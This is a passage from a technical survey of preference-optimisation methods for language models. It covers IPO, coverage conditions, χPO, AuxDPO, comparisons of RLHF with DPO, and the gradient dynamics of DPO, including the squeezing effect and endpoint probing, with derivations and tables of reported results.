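Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log odds. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two rewards is the log odds of the preference, which increases by one when the probability goes from 0.5 to 0.73 and again by one when it goes from 0.99 to 0.996. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability itself, which cannot exceed one:

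$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ y')\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that generated the responses in the dataset. Let $P(y \succ \mu)$ be the average probability that $y$ beats a response drawn from $\mu$. It plays the part of the reward, so the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp\big(P(y \succ \mu)/\beta\big)$$

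As in the derivation of DPO, comparing two responses removes the partition function. Define $h$ as the difference between their log probability ratios, which is the reward margin divided by $\beta$:

$$h_\pi(y, y') = \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \log \frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}$$

For the best policy, $h$ equals $\big(P(y \succ \mu) - P(y' \succ \mu)\big)/\beta$. A developer who knew these average win rates could train the policy to match this value by least squares, but the dataset contains only individual labels, $I = 1$ if $y$ won and $I = 0$ if it lost. The paper proves that replacing the difference in win rates with $I$ changes the expected squared error only by a constant. This holds because both responses come independently from $\mu$, and $h$ is a difference of two terms that each depend on one response. Expanding the squares and averaging therefore leaves each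 response's label contributing only through its average win rate.

Each labelled pair provides two data points, one for each order of the responses. Their average squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(h - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\right)^2 + h^2\right] = \left(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4\beta^2}$$

where $h$ now compares the chosen response with the rejected one. Dropping the constant gives the IPO loss:

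$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\beta} \right)^2$$

The IPO loss is zero when $h = 1/(2\beta)$, which is a reward margin of 0.5. In the worked example from the previous section, $\beta$ is 0.1, the chosen response has gained 2 in log probability and the rejected one has lost 8, so $h$ is 10 and the IPO loss is 25. Increasing $h$ further would lower the DPO loss but raise the IPO loss, which is lowest when $h$ is 5.

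The table compares the best reward margins for a pair in isolation, given the share of raters who prefer the chosen response. For IPO, the best margin is that share minus 0.5.

| Share preferring the chosen response | Best margin, DPO | Best margin, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 1 | Infinite | 0.50 |

With two responses, a uniform reference model and unanimous raters, IPO's best policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.62 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.51 at $\beta = 10$. DPO's best policy gives it a probability of 1 in both cases. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained small policies on three comparisons that together ranked three responses. DPO learned to always choose the top response at every $\beta$ they tried, but IPO stayed close to the uniform reference model when $\beta$ was large. They left tests on language models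 to later work.

IPO's finite margin still leaves two problems. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls only the ratio between the two probabilities, so both could move far from their reference values without changing the loss. Chen, Malladi and colleagues prove that a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks a pair wrongly if the reference model's log probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the chosen one by more than $1/(2\beta)$. In the worked example, the difference is 5. At $\beta = 0.2$ the target margin is 2.5, so a policy with zero loss would still give the rejected response about 12 times the probability of the chosen one.

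### What a fixed dataset must cover

Both losses compare only the responses in the dataset, so they may not determine how much probability a policy should give to other responses. Suppose there are three responses and the dataset compares only the first two. If the best ratio between them is 1.65 to 1, a policy with probabilities of 0.62, 0.38 and 0 has the same loss as one with 0.0062, 0.0038 and 0.99. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique best policy if the dataset's distribution and the reference model give positive probability to the same responses.

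Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, studied how much coverage DPO needs. They assume that the responses come from the reference model, and define global coverage as the existence of a constant $C$ such that, for every policy, prompt and response,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

If this holds and the implicit reward has mean squared error $\varepsilon$ on responses from the reference model, then the RLHF objective for DPO's policy falls short of the best policy's by at most a constant multiple of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

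Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. In a counterexample by Song and colleagues, the reference model generates only the first two of three possible responses. Suppose the policy's implicit rewards for those two are both 0.1 too low. The difference between them is still correct, so the DPO loss is as low as it can be. But the probability of each is its optimal value multiplied by $\exp(-0.1/\beta)$, and the third response gets the remaining probability. That is about 10% with $\beta = 1$ and 63% with $\beta = 0.1$. Because the reference model never generates the third response, the policy's KL divergence from it is infinite. Song and colleagues prove the same failure for IPO.

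A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite, but global coverage is still unrealistic. A distribution over $N$ responses gives at least one of them a probability of $1/N$ or less, and an unrestricted policy could write that response every time. $C$ is therefore at least $N$, which is enormous for responses of ordinary length. However, the counterexample shows only that a bad policy can have a low loss. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) notes that it is unclear whether DPO training would produce such a policy.

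RLHF needs less coverage because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. If the learned rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the policy can gain at most $2R$ in reward over the reference model. An optimal policy's penalty cannot exceed that gain, so its KL divergence is at most $2R/\beta$. The constant has to hold only for policies within that bound, a condition that Song and colleagues call local coverage. The local constant is never larger than the global one, but it can still be very large, because a policy with a moderate KL divergence may write a few responses far more often than the reference model does.

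The analysis suggests a simple repair. Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) keeps the DPO loss on the stored pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on new responses from the policy, which need no labels. Song and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts with both methods:

| Model | Method | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
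| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO also raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 30.7%, while DPO raised it to 28.4%. These results support the idea that DPO's penalty is too weak on responses outside the training data, though HyPO is less convenient than DPO because it must generate text during training.

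### A stronger penalty on rare responses

Another approach keeps training offline and changes the penalty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, address overoptimisation, in which a model gets worse as alignment training continues. Their method, χPO, adds the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left( \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1 \right)^2$$

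The square makes it expensive to write a response much more often than the reference model does. With both penalties, the relationship between the reward and the best policy becomes

$$r(x, y) = \beta \left( \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right) + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The last term cancels within a pair, as the partition function does in DPO, so the core of the loss changes only by adding the ratio to its logarithm. At $\beta = 0.1$, raising a response's implicit reward by 1 from its starting value multiplies its probability by about 22,000 in DPO, but by only about 8.8 in χPO.

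The guarantee for χPO depends on how well the data cover the best policy, rather than every policy. Let $C^*$ be the ratio of the best policy's probability to the reference model's, averaged over responses from the best policy. The full version of *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* bounds the shortfall in expected reward by a multiple of $\sqrt{C^* \varepsilon^2}$ plus smaller terms, where $\varepsilon^2$ is a statistical error that shrinks as the dataset grows. To reach this bound, a developer must set $\beta$ using $C^*$, which is normally unknown. The proof also assumes that the policy can express the reward under the new penalty.

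*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the logistic loss in χPO with a squared loss on probabilities to handle corrupted or privacy-protected labels. Collecting new pairs during training can also improve coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves, in a simplified setting, that with large enough batches each update produces a policy whose samples cover the target better, which makes later pairs more informative.

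### How the choice of pairs moves the optimum

Even with full coverage and unlimited labels, the best policy can depend on which responses developers compare. IPO, for example, rewards a response for its average win rate against the responses in the dataset, counting its win rate against itself as 50%. Suppose response A beats responses B and C 55% of the time each, and B beats C 95% of the time. If the dataset samples all three equally, A averages 0.53 and B averages 0.63. IPO then makes B the most likely response, although most raters prefer A to B. If the dataset is 50% A, 45% B and 5% C, A averages 0.53 and B averages 0.50, so IPO makes A the most likely response.

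Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that no fixed sampling distribution avoids such errors for every set of preferences. However, if one response beats all the others, some sampling distribution makes IPO rank it first. The distribution they construct samples good responses more often, as a well-trained model would. The ranking does not depend on sampling if preferences are consistent enough, as all preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model are. Under that model, DPO's best policy does not depend on sampling at all if the policy can express the true reward.

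Sampling good responses more often can make IPO's policy less varied, because it widens the probability gaps between the best responses under structural conditions that some Bradley-Terry preferences meet. Chen, He and colleagues also analysed repeated rounds of IPO in which the current policy supplies new pairs and may become the new reference model. If the current policy fully replaces the reference model in each round and preferences are consistent, all the probability ends up on the top response. If preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the policy can oscillate without settling.

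They found both patterns when they simulated the process on preferences derived from human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset. The data included 118 cyclic sets of four responses and 4,924 consistent ones. The simulations applied the exact update formula to four probabilities, so they show what the objective favours but not how quickly a language model would reach that outcome. The theory for DPO gives similar results.

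### When the policy cannot express the true reward

If a language model's limited set of parameters cannot represent the true reward, the problem is misspecified. Gopalan and colleagues show what DPO finds in that case. Let $n_{y,y'}$ be the number of comparisons between two responses, $r^*$ the true reward and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of implicit rewards that the policy can express. With labels from the Bradley-Terry model, DPO selects

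$$\hat{r} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{y, y'} n_{y,y'} \; D_{\text{KL}}\big( P_{r^*}(y \succ y') \,\|\, P_r(y \succ y') \big)$$

The expected loss on a comparison is this divergence plus the entropy of the label, which training cannot change. DPO therefore projects the true reward onto the rewards that the policy can express, with the pair counts as weights. If the true reward is in $\mathcal{R}$, every divergence can be zero and the weights do not matter. Otherwise, fitting some pairs well means fitting others badly, and the weights determine which pairs are fitted well.

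Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has $\theta = 0$, so it gives each response a probability of one third and has a mean reward of 2.00. The implicit reward of response 1 exceeds that of response 3 by $\beta\theta$, and the implicit reward of response 2 is lower than that of response 3 by the same amount. Each type of comparison calls for a different $\theta$, shown here for $\beta = 2$:

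| Comparison | True difference in reward | Implicit difference | Value of $\theta$ that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 3 | 1 | $\beta\theta$ | 0.5 |
| 1 against 2 | −1 | $2\beta\theta$ | −0.25 |
| 2 against 3 | 2 | $-\beta\theta$ | −1 |

If comparisons of responses 1 and 3 dominate the dataset, DPO gives a $\theta$ near 0.5. The probabilities become about 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31, and the mean reward falls to about 1.88. The best response becomes the least likely, even with unlimited correct labels. RLHF with an accurate reward model would move $\theta$ the other way, to about −0.33, giving probabilities of 0.23, 0.45 and 0.32 and a mean reward of 2.13.

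DPO moves $\theta$ in the wrong direction only when the dataset is quite unbalanced, with comparisons of 1 and 3 outnumbering each of the other two types by more than about 3.6 to 1. With equal numbers of each comparison, DPO gives a $\theta$ of about −0.21, which is in the right direction.

The reference model in this example covers every response, with $C = 3$, so global coverage alone does not guarantee a good policy. This is consistent with the guarantee of Song and colleagues, which also requires the implicit reward to be accurate on average. A policy with one parameter cannot meet that requirement here. Limited capacity can break DPO's equivalence with RLHF, and Kong et al. (2025), in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that unavoidable constraints on optimisation can undermine it too.

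### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues designed AuxDPO to remove the dependence on pair counts. They start from what RLHF does when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays close to the reference model. The best parameters are then approximately

$$\theta^* \approx \theta_0 + \frac{1}{\beta} F^{\dagger} A\, r^*$$

where $\theta_0$ contains the reference model's parameters. The matrix $A$ holds the gradient of each response's probability, and $F^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the policy is to its parameters. The reward affects the result only through the product $A r^*$. Adding any vector $\delta$ for which $A\delta = 0$ therefore changes the reward but not the best policy.

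In the three-response example, increasing $\theta$ slightly from zero moves probability from response 2 to response 1 and leaves the probability of response 3 unchanged. The condition $A\delta = 0$ therefore means $\delta$ is the same for responses 1 and 2. The approximation gives $\theta^* = -0.25$, with implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0. Subtracting these from the true rewards gives $\delta$ values of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which meet the condition. Together, the implicit reward and $\delta$ can match the true reward exactly, so every comparison fits and the pair counts no longer affect the result.

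AuxDPO learns a value of $\delta$ for each response in the dataset alongside the policy. For $n$ pairs, its loss is

$$-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big( m_i + \delta_{w,i} - \delta_{l,i} \big) + \lambda \left\| \frac{1}{2n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( \delta_{w,i} \nabla \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}) + \delta_{l,i} \nabla \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i}) \big) \right\|^2$$

where $m_i$ is the usual reward margin. The second term keeps $A\delta$ close to zero. Without it, the extra values could explain all the labels and the policy would have no reason to change. For large models, AuxDPO applies this term to one batch at a time, because the full matrix of gradients would be too big.

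Gopalan and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B using MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They trained the model either on UltraFeedback or on pairs of correct and incorrect answers from MMLU-Pro itself, then measured how often it answered held-out questions correctly:

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
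| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

Training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered accuracy in some subjects. In history, for example, accuracy fell from 38.1% to 32.6% with DPO but rose to 47.4% with AuxDPO. In tests with smaller models, AuxDPO also had a clear advantage when the researchers trained only the last layer or a small set of added parameters, where misspecification should be worst. But the reported comparisons leave out RLHF, so they do not show whether AuxDPO works by bringing the policy closer to RLHF's solution. The additional values might help in other ways, such as by absorbing labels that the policy would otherwise overfit.

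### When RLHF wins and when DPO wins

The reward model in RLHF also has limited capacity. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares RLHF and DPO according to whether the policy or the reward model is too weak. It assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and measures success by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
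|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimal policy** | Both methods find the optimal policy | DPO finds the optimal policy, but RLHF may not |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF finds the best policy available, but DPO may not | Either method may do better |

DPO can do better than RLHF in the three-response example if the reward model is restricted instead of the policy. Suppose the policy can take any form, but the reward model can only give scores of $\theta$, $-\theta$ and 0. If comparisons of responses 1 and 3 dominate, the reward model learns scores of about 1, −1 and 0. RLHF with $\beta = 2$ then produces the same poor policy as before, with a mean reward of 1.88. DPO fits all the comparisons and reaches the optimal policy, with a mean reward of 2.32. RLHF cannot recover information that its reward model has lost. This could matter in practice because developers often use a reward model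 that is smaller than the policy. OpenAI's InstructGPT, for example, paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

Online DPO, which collects new pairs during training, does not always outperform offline DPO. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which only the policy model is too weak and online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampling method designed to approximate the RLHF objective. When the policy and reward models are both too weak but can express the same set of rewards, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

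They argue that the policy is more likely than the reward model to be the weak one, because it has a more complicated function to learn. A reward model scores a complete response, while a policy must choose each token to account for the reward of everything that might follow, which depends on the reference model as well as on the true reward.

The researchers tested the predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. When both were weak, RLHF did worse than online DPO, which the researchers attribute to a particularly weak reward model.

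### How many preference pairs each method needs

With limited data, RLHF can outperform DPO even if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the best policy. Shi and colleagues prove this for a task with two-token responses. Each token has $d$ numerical features, but the first token's contribution to the reward depends on only $k$ of them. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, but a policy cannot, because its choice of the first token must also reflect the expected reward from the second, which can involve all $d$ features.

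The bounds concern the mean squared error in the estimated reward differences, with $n$ preference pairs:

| Method | Error, ignoring constants and minor factors |
|---|---|
| Reward model, searching for the best $k$ features | At most $k \log d / n$ |
| Reward model, with a cheaper penalty that favours few features | At most $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$ |
| DPO | At least $d / n$, once $n$ is around $d^2$ or more |

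With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, $k \log d$ is about 69, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as many pairs as the best reward model for the same error. But the lower bound for DPO applies here only from about a million pairs, and with that many, the bound for the reward estimator that needs less computation is larger than the one for DPO. The proof therefore shows an advantage over DPO only for the reward estimator that searches over sets of features, which usually takes too much computation when there are many features.

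The researchers also trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for which answer is better and which is safer. As the number of pairs fell, the explicit reward model became more accurate than DPO's implicit reward on both types of label. The direction of this result agrees with the theory, but the experiment did not test whether sparsity was the cause. The implicit reward's dependence on particular words, which Razin and colleagues identified, could produce a similar gap.

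## The gradient update, pair by pair

Training approaches the best policy in small steps. Each step moves the parameters opposite to the gradient of the loss on a batch of pairs, which is the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For DPO, the gradient splits into a few simple factors that show how much each pair contributes and what it changes.

### The gradient of the DPO loss

Let $m$ be the reward margin of a pair. The DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-(1 - \sigma(m))$, which equals $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so the margin changes only through the policy's two log probabilities, each multiplied by $\beta$. The chain rule then gives

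$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \, \sigma(-m) \, \big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l) \big]$$

A training step moves against this gradient. The first term in the brackets pushes the probability of the chosen response up, and the second pushes the probability of the rejected response down, both with the same multiplier. Because both terms act on the same parameters, the chosen response can still become less likely, as the next section explains.

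The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the gradient weight. It equals the probability, under the implicit reward, that a judge would prefer the rejected response. At the first step, when the policy is still a copy of the reference model, every pair has a weight of 0.5, even if the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. In the worked pair, where the margin has reached 1.0, the weight is 0.27. At a margin of 3 it is 0.05, so the pair contributes very little to the update.

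If the implicit reward ranks the rejected response above the chosen one, the pair's weight rises from its starting value of 0.5 but stays below 1. A mislabelled pair can therefore keep a high weight. For example, if the policy has correctly learned to prefer the response labelled as rejected, and the chosen response's implicit reward is 3 lower, the weight is 0.95.

Beta appears both in front of the weight and inside the margin. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, point out that its effect depends on how well the policy already separates the pair. The table gives the full multiplier, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, for three values of $h$, the margin divided by $\beta$:

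| $h$ | Multiplier, $\beta = 0.1$ | Multiplier, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.073 | 0.497 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.003 |

A larger $\beta$ produces a larger gradient at first and a smaller one once the policy has moved far enough. RMSprop, the optimiser Rafailov and colleagues used, removes part of this difference. It divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant factor in front of the loss has little effect. The $\beta$ inside the margin still matters because it changes how much one pair counts relative to another.

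### Training without the weight

Without the weight, the method raises the log probability of every chosen response and lowers that of every rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues tried this as a baseline, known as unlikelihood training. They describe the resulting model's summaries of Reddit posts as generally meaningless, and one of the two they print consists almost entirely of the word "when". They left the baseline out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons.

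The first step of DPO has the same direction as this baseline's, because all pairs have equal weight at that point. The methods differ only later, when DPO gives less weight to pairs with large margins. The baseline makes no such reduction, and it can always lower its loss by making rejected responses less likely, because a log probability can fall without limit.

Removing the weight also removes the reference model, which appears nowhere else in the DPO gradient. The experiment therefore shows that training needs some limit on how strongly it lowers the probability of rejected responses, but not that DPO's particular weight is the best one.

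### One form for several losses

Other preference losses have gradients of the same form, a multiplier times a difference between two log-probability gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -c \, \big[ \nabla_\theta \ell(y_w) - \nabla_\theta \ell(y_l) \big]$$

For DPO, IPO and the hinge loss from SLiC-HF, $\ell(y)$ is the log probability of the response. For SimPO (2024), which uses no reference model, $\ell(y)$ is the log probability divided by the number of tokens, $|y|$. The SimPO loss is $-\log \sigma(s - \gamma)$, where $s = \beta\,[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)]$ and $\gamma$ is a target margin.

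The table applies each formula to the worked pair before training and later, when the DPO margin is 1.0. It uses $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO and IPO, and a hinge threshold of $\delta = 1$. The SimPO values use $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$, and assumed lengths of 40 tokens for the chosen response and 20 for the rejected one.

| Loss | Multiplier $c$ | Before training | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ | 0.05 | 0.027 |
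| IPO | $1/\beta - 2h$ | 10 | −10 |
| Hinge | 1 if $\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l) < \delta$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SimPO | $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma - s)$ | 0.76 | 0.40 |

Changes within a row are comparable, but sizes in different rows are not, because developers choose a learning rate for each loss. DPO's multiplier shrinks gradually and never reaches zero. The hinge loss's multiplier stays constant until the pair reaches the threshold and then drops to zero, which leaves only SLiC-HF's SFT term. IPO's multiplier becomes negative once the pair passes its target, so the next step would push the chosen response's probability down and the rejected one's up.

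At the start of training, DPO and IPO each give every pair the same weight, because both measure change from the reference model. The hinge loss and SimPO use the policy's own probabilities, so a pair that the SFT model already ranks well can start with a low or zero weight.

Length normalisation changes each token's weight in the gradient. DPO gives every token in both responses the same multiplier, so a longer response contributes more terms to the gradient. SimPO divides the multiplier by the response's length. In the example, before training, the multiplier is 0.019 for each token in the chosen response and 0.038 for each token in the rejected one, which is half as long.

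### Inside a response: which tokens change

To choose the next token, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If token $k$ has logit $z_k$ and probability $p_k$, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_k & \text{if } i = k \\ -p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Raising the log probability of a token raises its logit and lowers all the others in proportion to their probabilities. Lowering the log probability does the reverse.

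Before the multiplier is applied, the DPO gradient gives a chosen token with a probability of 0.9 an upward push of only 0.1 on its logit. A rejected token with a probability of 0.001 gets a downward push of 0.999. The less probable a rejected token already is, the stronger the downward push.

*InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that the gradient of the log probability, written as $\nabla \pi / \pi$, becomes extremely large as the probability of the rejected response approaches zero. However, the numerator shrinks too. The formula above shows that the push on any logit never exceeds 1 for each token, so the gradient stays bounded unless the logits become much more sensitive to the parameters.

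The InfoPO loss still addresses the imbalance by replacing the shared multiplier with 1 for the chosen response and $\pi_\theta(y_l)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$ for the rejected one. In the worked pair, the rejected response's log probability has fallen by 8, so its multiplier has dropped to 0.0003.

When the two responses share text, parts of the gradient cancel. Suppose the chosen response is "The capital is Paris." and the rejected one is "The capital is Lyon." The first three words have the same context in both, so the upward and downward pushes on them cancel. At the fourth word, the target differs but the context is the same, so the terms that depend on the model's current probabilities cancel. This leaves a push of +1 on the logit for "Paris", −1 on the logit for "Lyon", and none on the logit for any other word.

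If one answer ends in "Paris." and the other in "Lyon.", the full stops are the same token in different contexts, and their opposing updates cancel only to the extent that the network treats those contexts alike. Two answers written independently usually diverge within a few words, after which little cancels exactly. DPO also applies the same multiplier to every token in the pair, so when it pushes down a rejected answer, it gives a harmless phrase the same weight as the mistake that made the answer worse.

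### The squeezing effect

Where contexts differ, the downward push can have a surprising side effect. Ren and Sutherland studied it for a single prediction, with no upward push to offset it. One step of size $s$ against token $k$ changes the logits as follows:

$$z_i \rightarrow z_i + s\,p_i \;\; \text{for } i \neq k, \qquad z_k \rightarrow z_k - s\,(1 - p_k)$$

Every other logit rises in proportion to the token's current probability, so the most probable token gets the largest rise. The table shows the result for a vocabulary of four tokens and $s = 1$:

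| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Pushing down D frees less than 0.01 of probability, yet A gains 0.08. Most of that gain comes from B and C, which the update did not target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Pushing down A instead frees a lot of probability, and all the other tokens gain.

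An update that pushes down one token provably always lowers that token's probability and raises that of the most probable other token. The effect on the remaining tokens depends on the distribution. If all tokens start equally likely, the freed probability spreads evenly. If one token dominates, as is common in a fine-tuned language model, all the others tend to lose probability. In a simulation with 50 options, pushing down one with a probability of about 0.00001 made even fairly likely options lose probability to the most likely one.

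The effect should therefore be worse for off-policy data, because the model is unlikely to have written the rejected responses itself. The proof, though, covers only one gradient step of a model whose internal features stay fixed while the output layer learns. It also leaves out the chosen response, whose upward push can cancel the effect when the contexts match.

### Where the probability goes during DPO training

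Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 pairs from either Anthropic's dialogue dataset or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked the log probabilities of responses not in the training pairs, including paraphrases of both answers, answers to other questions and random sentences.

During DPO, the tracked responses became less likely, including paraphrases of the chosen answers, though these fell more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected ones. To find out where the probability had gone, the researchers recorded the model's most probable next token at every position in each chosen response. In a run on the Anthropic data, the total log probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. SFT produced a smaller gain, from −130 to −90, for the responses it trained on directly.

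The model had thus become much more confident in its most likely outputs, which may be largely unrelated to what the judges preferred. Ren and Sutherland suggest this could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

They also tested a way to weaken the effect. Before DPO, they fine-tuned Qwen1.5-1.8B on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones would no longer be so improbable. Two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, then compared its answers with those of a model that had gone through SFT on chosen responses only:

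| DPO epochs | Win rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Win rate, Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Training on worse answers made the model slightly worse at first but better after DPO. The favourite tokens also gained less probability than in the standard procedure, as the explanation predicts. However, the altered procedure also doubled the number of SFT examples, which may have helped in other ways.

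Downward pushes are not harmful in themselves. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends the analysis to other training methods, attributes the squeezing effect to improperly applied gradient ascent. In the four-token example, the same push was harmless when it targeted a likely token.

### Separating the two pushes with endpoint probing

Both pushes affect the log probabilities that Ren and Sutherland tracked, so these measurements cannot show which push caused a change. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, accept the single-step analysis but dispute that it describes what the downward push does over a whole DPO run. They developed a method called endpoint probing to measure the two pushes separately.

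The method works backwards from the end of training. The final model answers a set of held-out prompts, and these answers are the endpoints. At each earlier checkpoint, the researchers compute the gradient of the SFT loss on the endpoints, $\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$, and the gradient of one part of the DPO loss, $\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{part}}$. The score is their inner product:

$$\delta = \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{part}}$$

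A part's score is positive if a small step on that part alone would make the final answers more likely, and negative if it would make them less likely. Gradients add, so the scores for the upward and downward pushes sum to the score for the full DPO update. When the researchers took actual steps on copies of the model, the changes in the endpoint loss matched the scores almost perfectly.

The first experiment tested a method for making models forget information, which works only by lowering the probability of responses. The method's scores were positive at every checkpoint, so lowering probabilities alone can steer a model consistently towards particular answers. This fits the idea that probability removed from one response moves to predictable alternatives.

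DPO gave a different picture. The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback after SFT, and used endpoints for two kinds of prompt. Some came from UltraFeedback itself, and others came from Anthropic's helpfulness data, which DPO had not used. The full update pointed towards the endpoints throughout, but the contributions of its parts varied:

| Endpoint prompts | Stage of training | Upward push on chosen | Downward push on rejected |
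|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Throughout | Towards the endpoints | No clear pull towards them |
| Anthropic | Early | Towards | Away |
| Anthropic | Late | Away | Towards |

For Qwen3-1.7B, the reversal came between steps 120 and 150. It also appeared when the researchers sampled the final answers at random instead of always taking the most probable token.

The score measures movement towards the final model's answers, whether or not those answers are good, so Wang and colleagues also removed each push during the stage when it pointed away from the endpoints. Removing the downward push early in training lowered the win rate, as did removing the upward push later. They conclude that the push pointing away acts as a regulariser, limiting how far the other moves the model. The test is suggestive but crude, because they did not rescale the remaining push, so each removal also changed the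 overall size of the updates.

These results weaken the case for treating the single-step squeezing effect as a stable force throughout training, but they do not directly contradict it. The squeezing effect concerns the token the model currently favours, while endpoint probing concerns the answers the model eventually gives. If the two differ, a downward push could strengthen the currently favoured token early in training and still point away from the final answer.

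The reversal does not seem to depend on off-policy data either. In a single run of online DPO, where Qwen3-1.7B generated new pairs as it trained, the two pushes again swapped roles. They did not swap in PPO or a related reinforcement learning method, GRPO. Throughout training with those methods, updates that made well-rewarded text more likely pointed towards the endpoints, and updates that made poorly rewarded text less likely pointed away from them.

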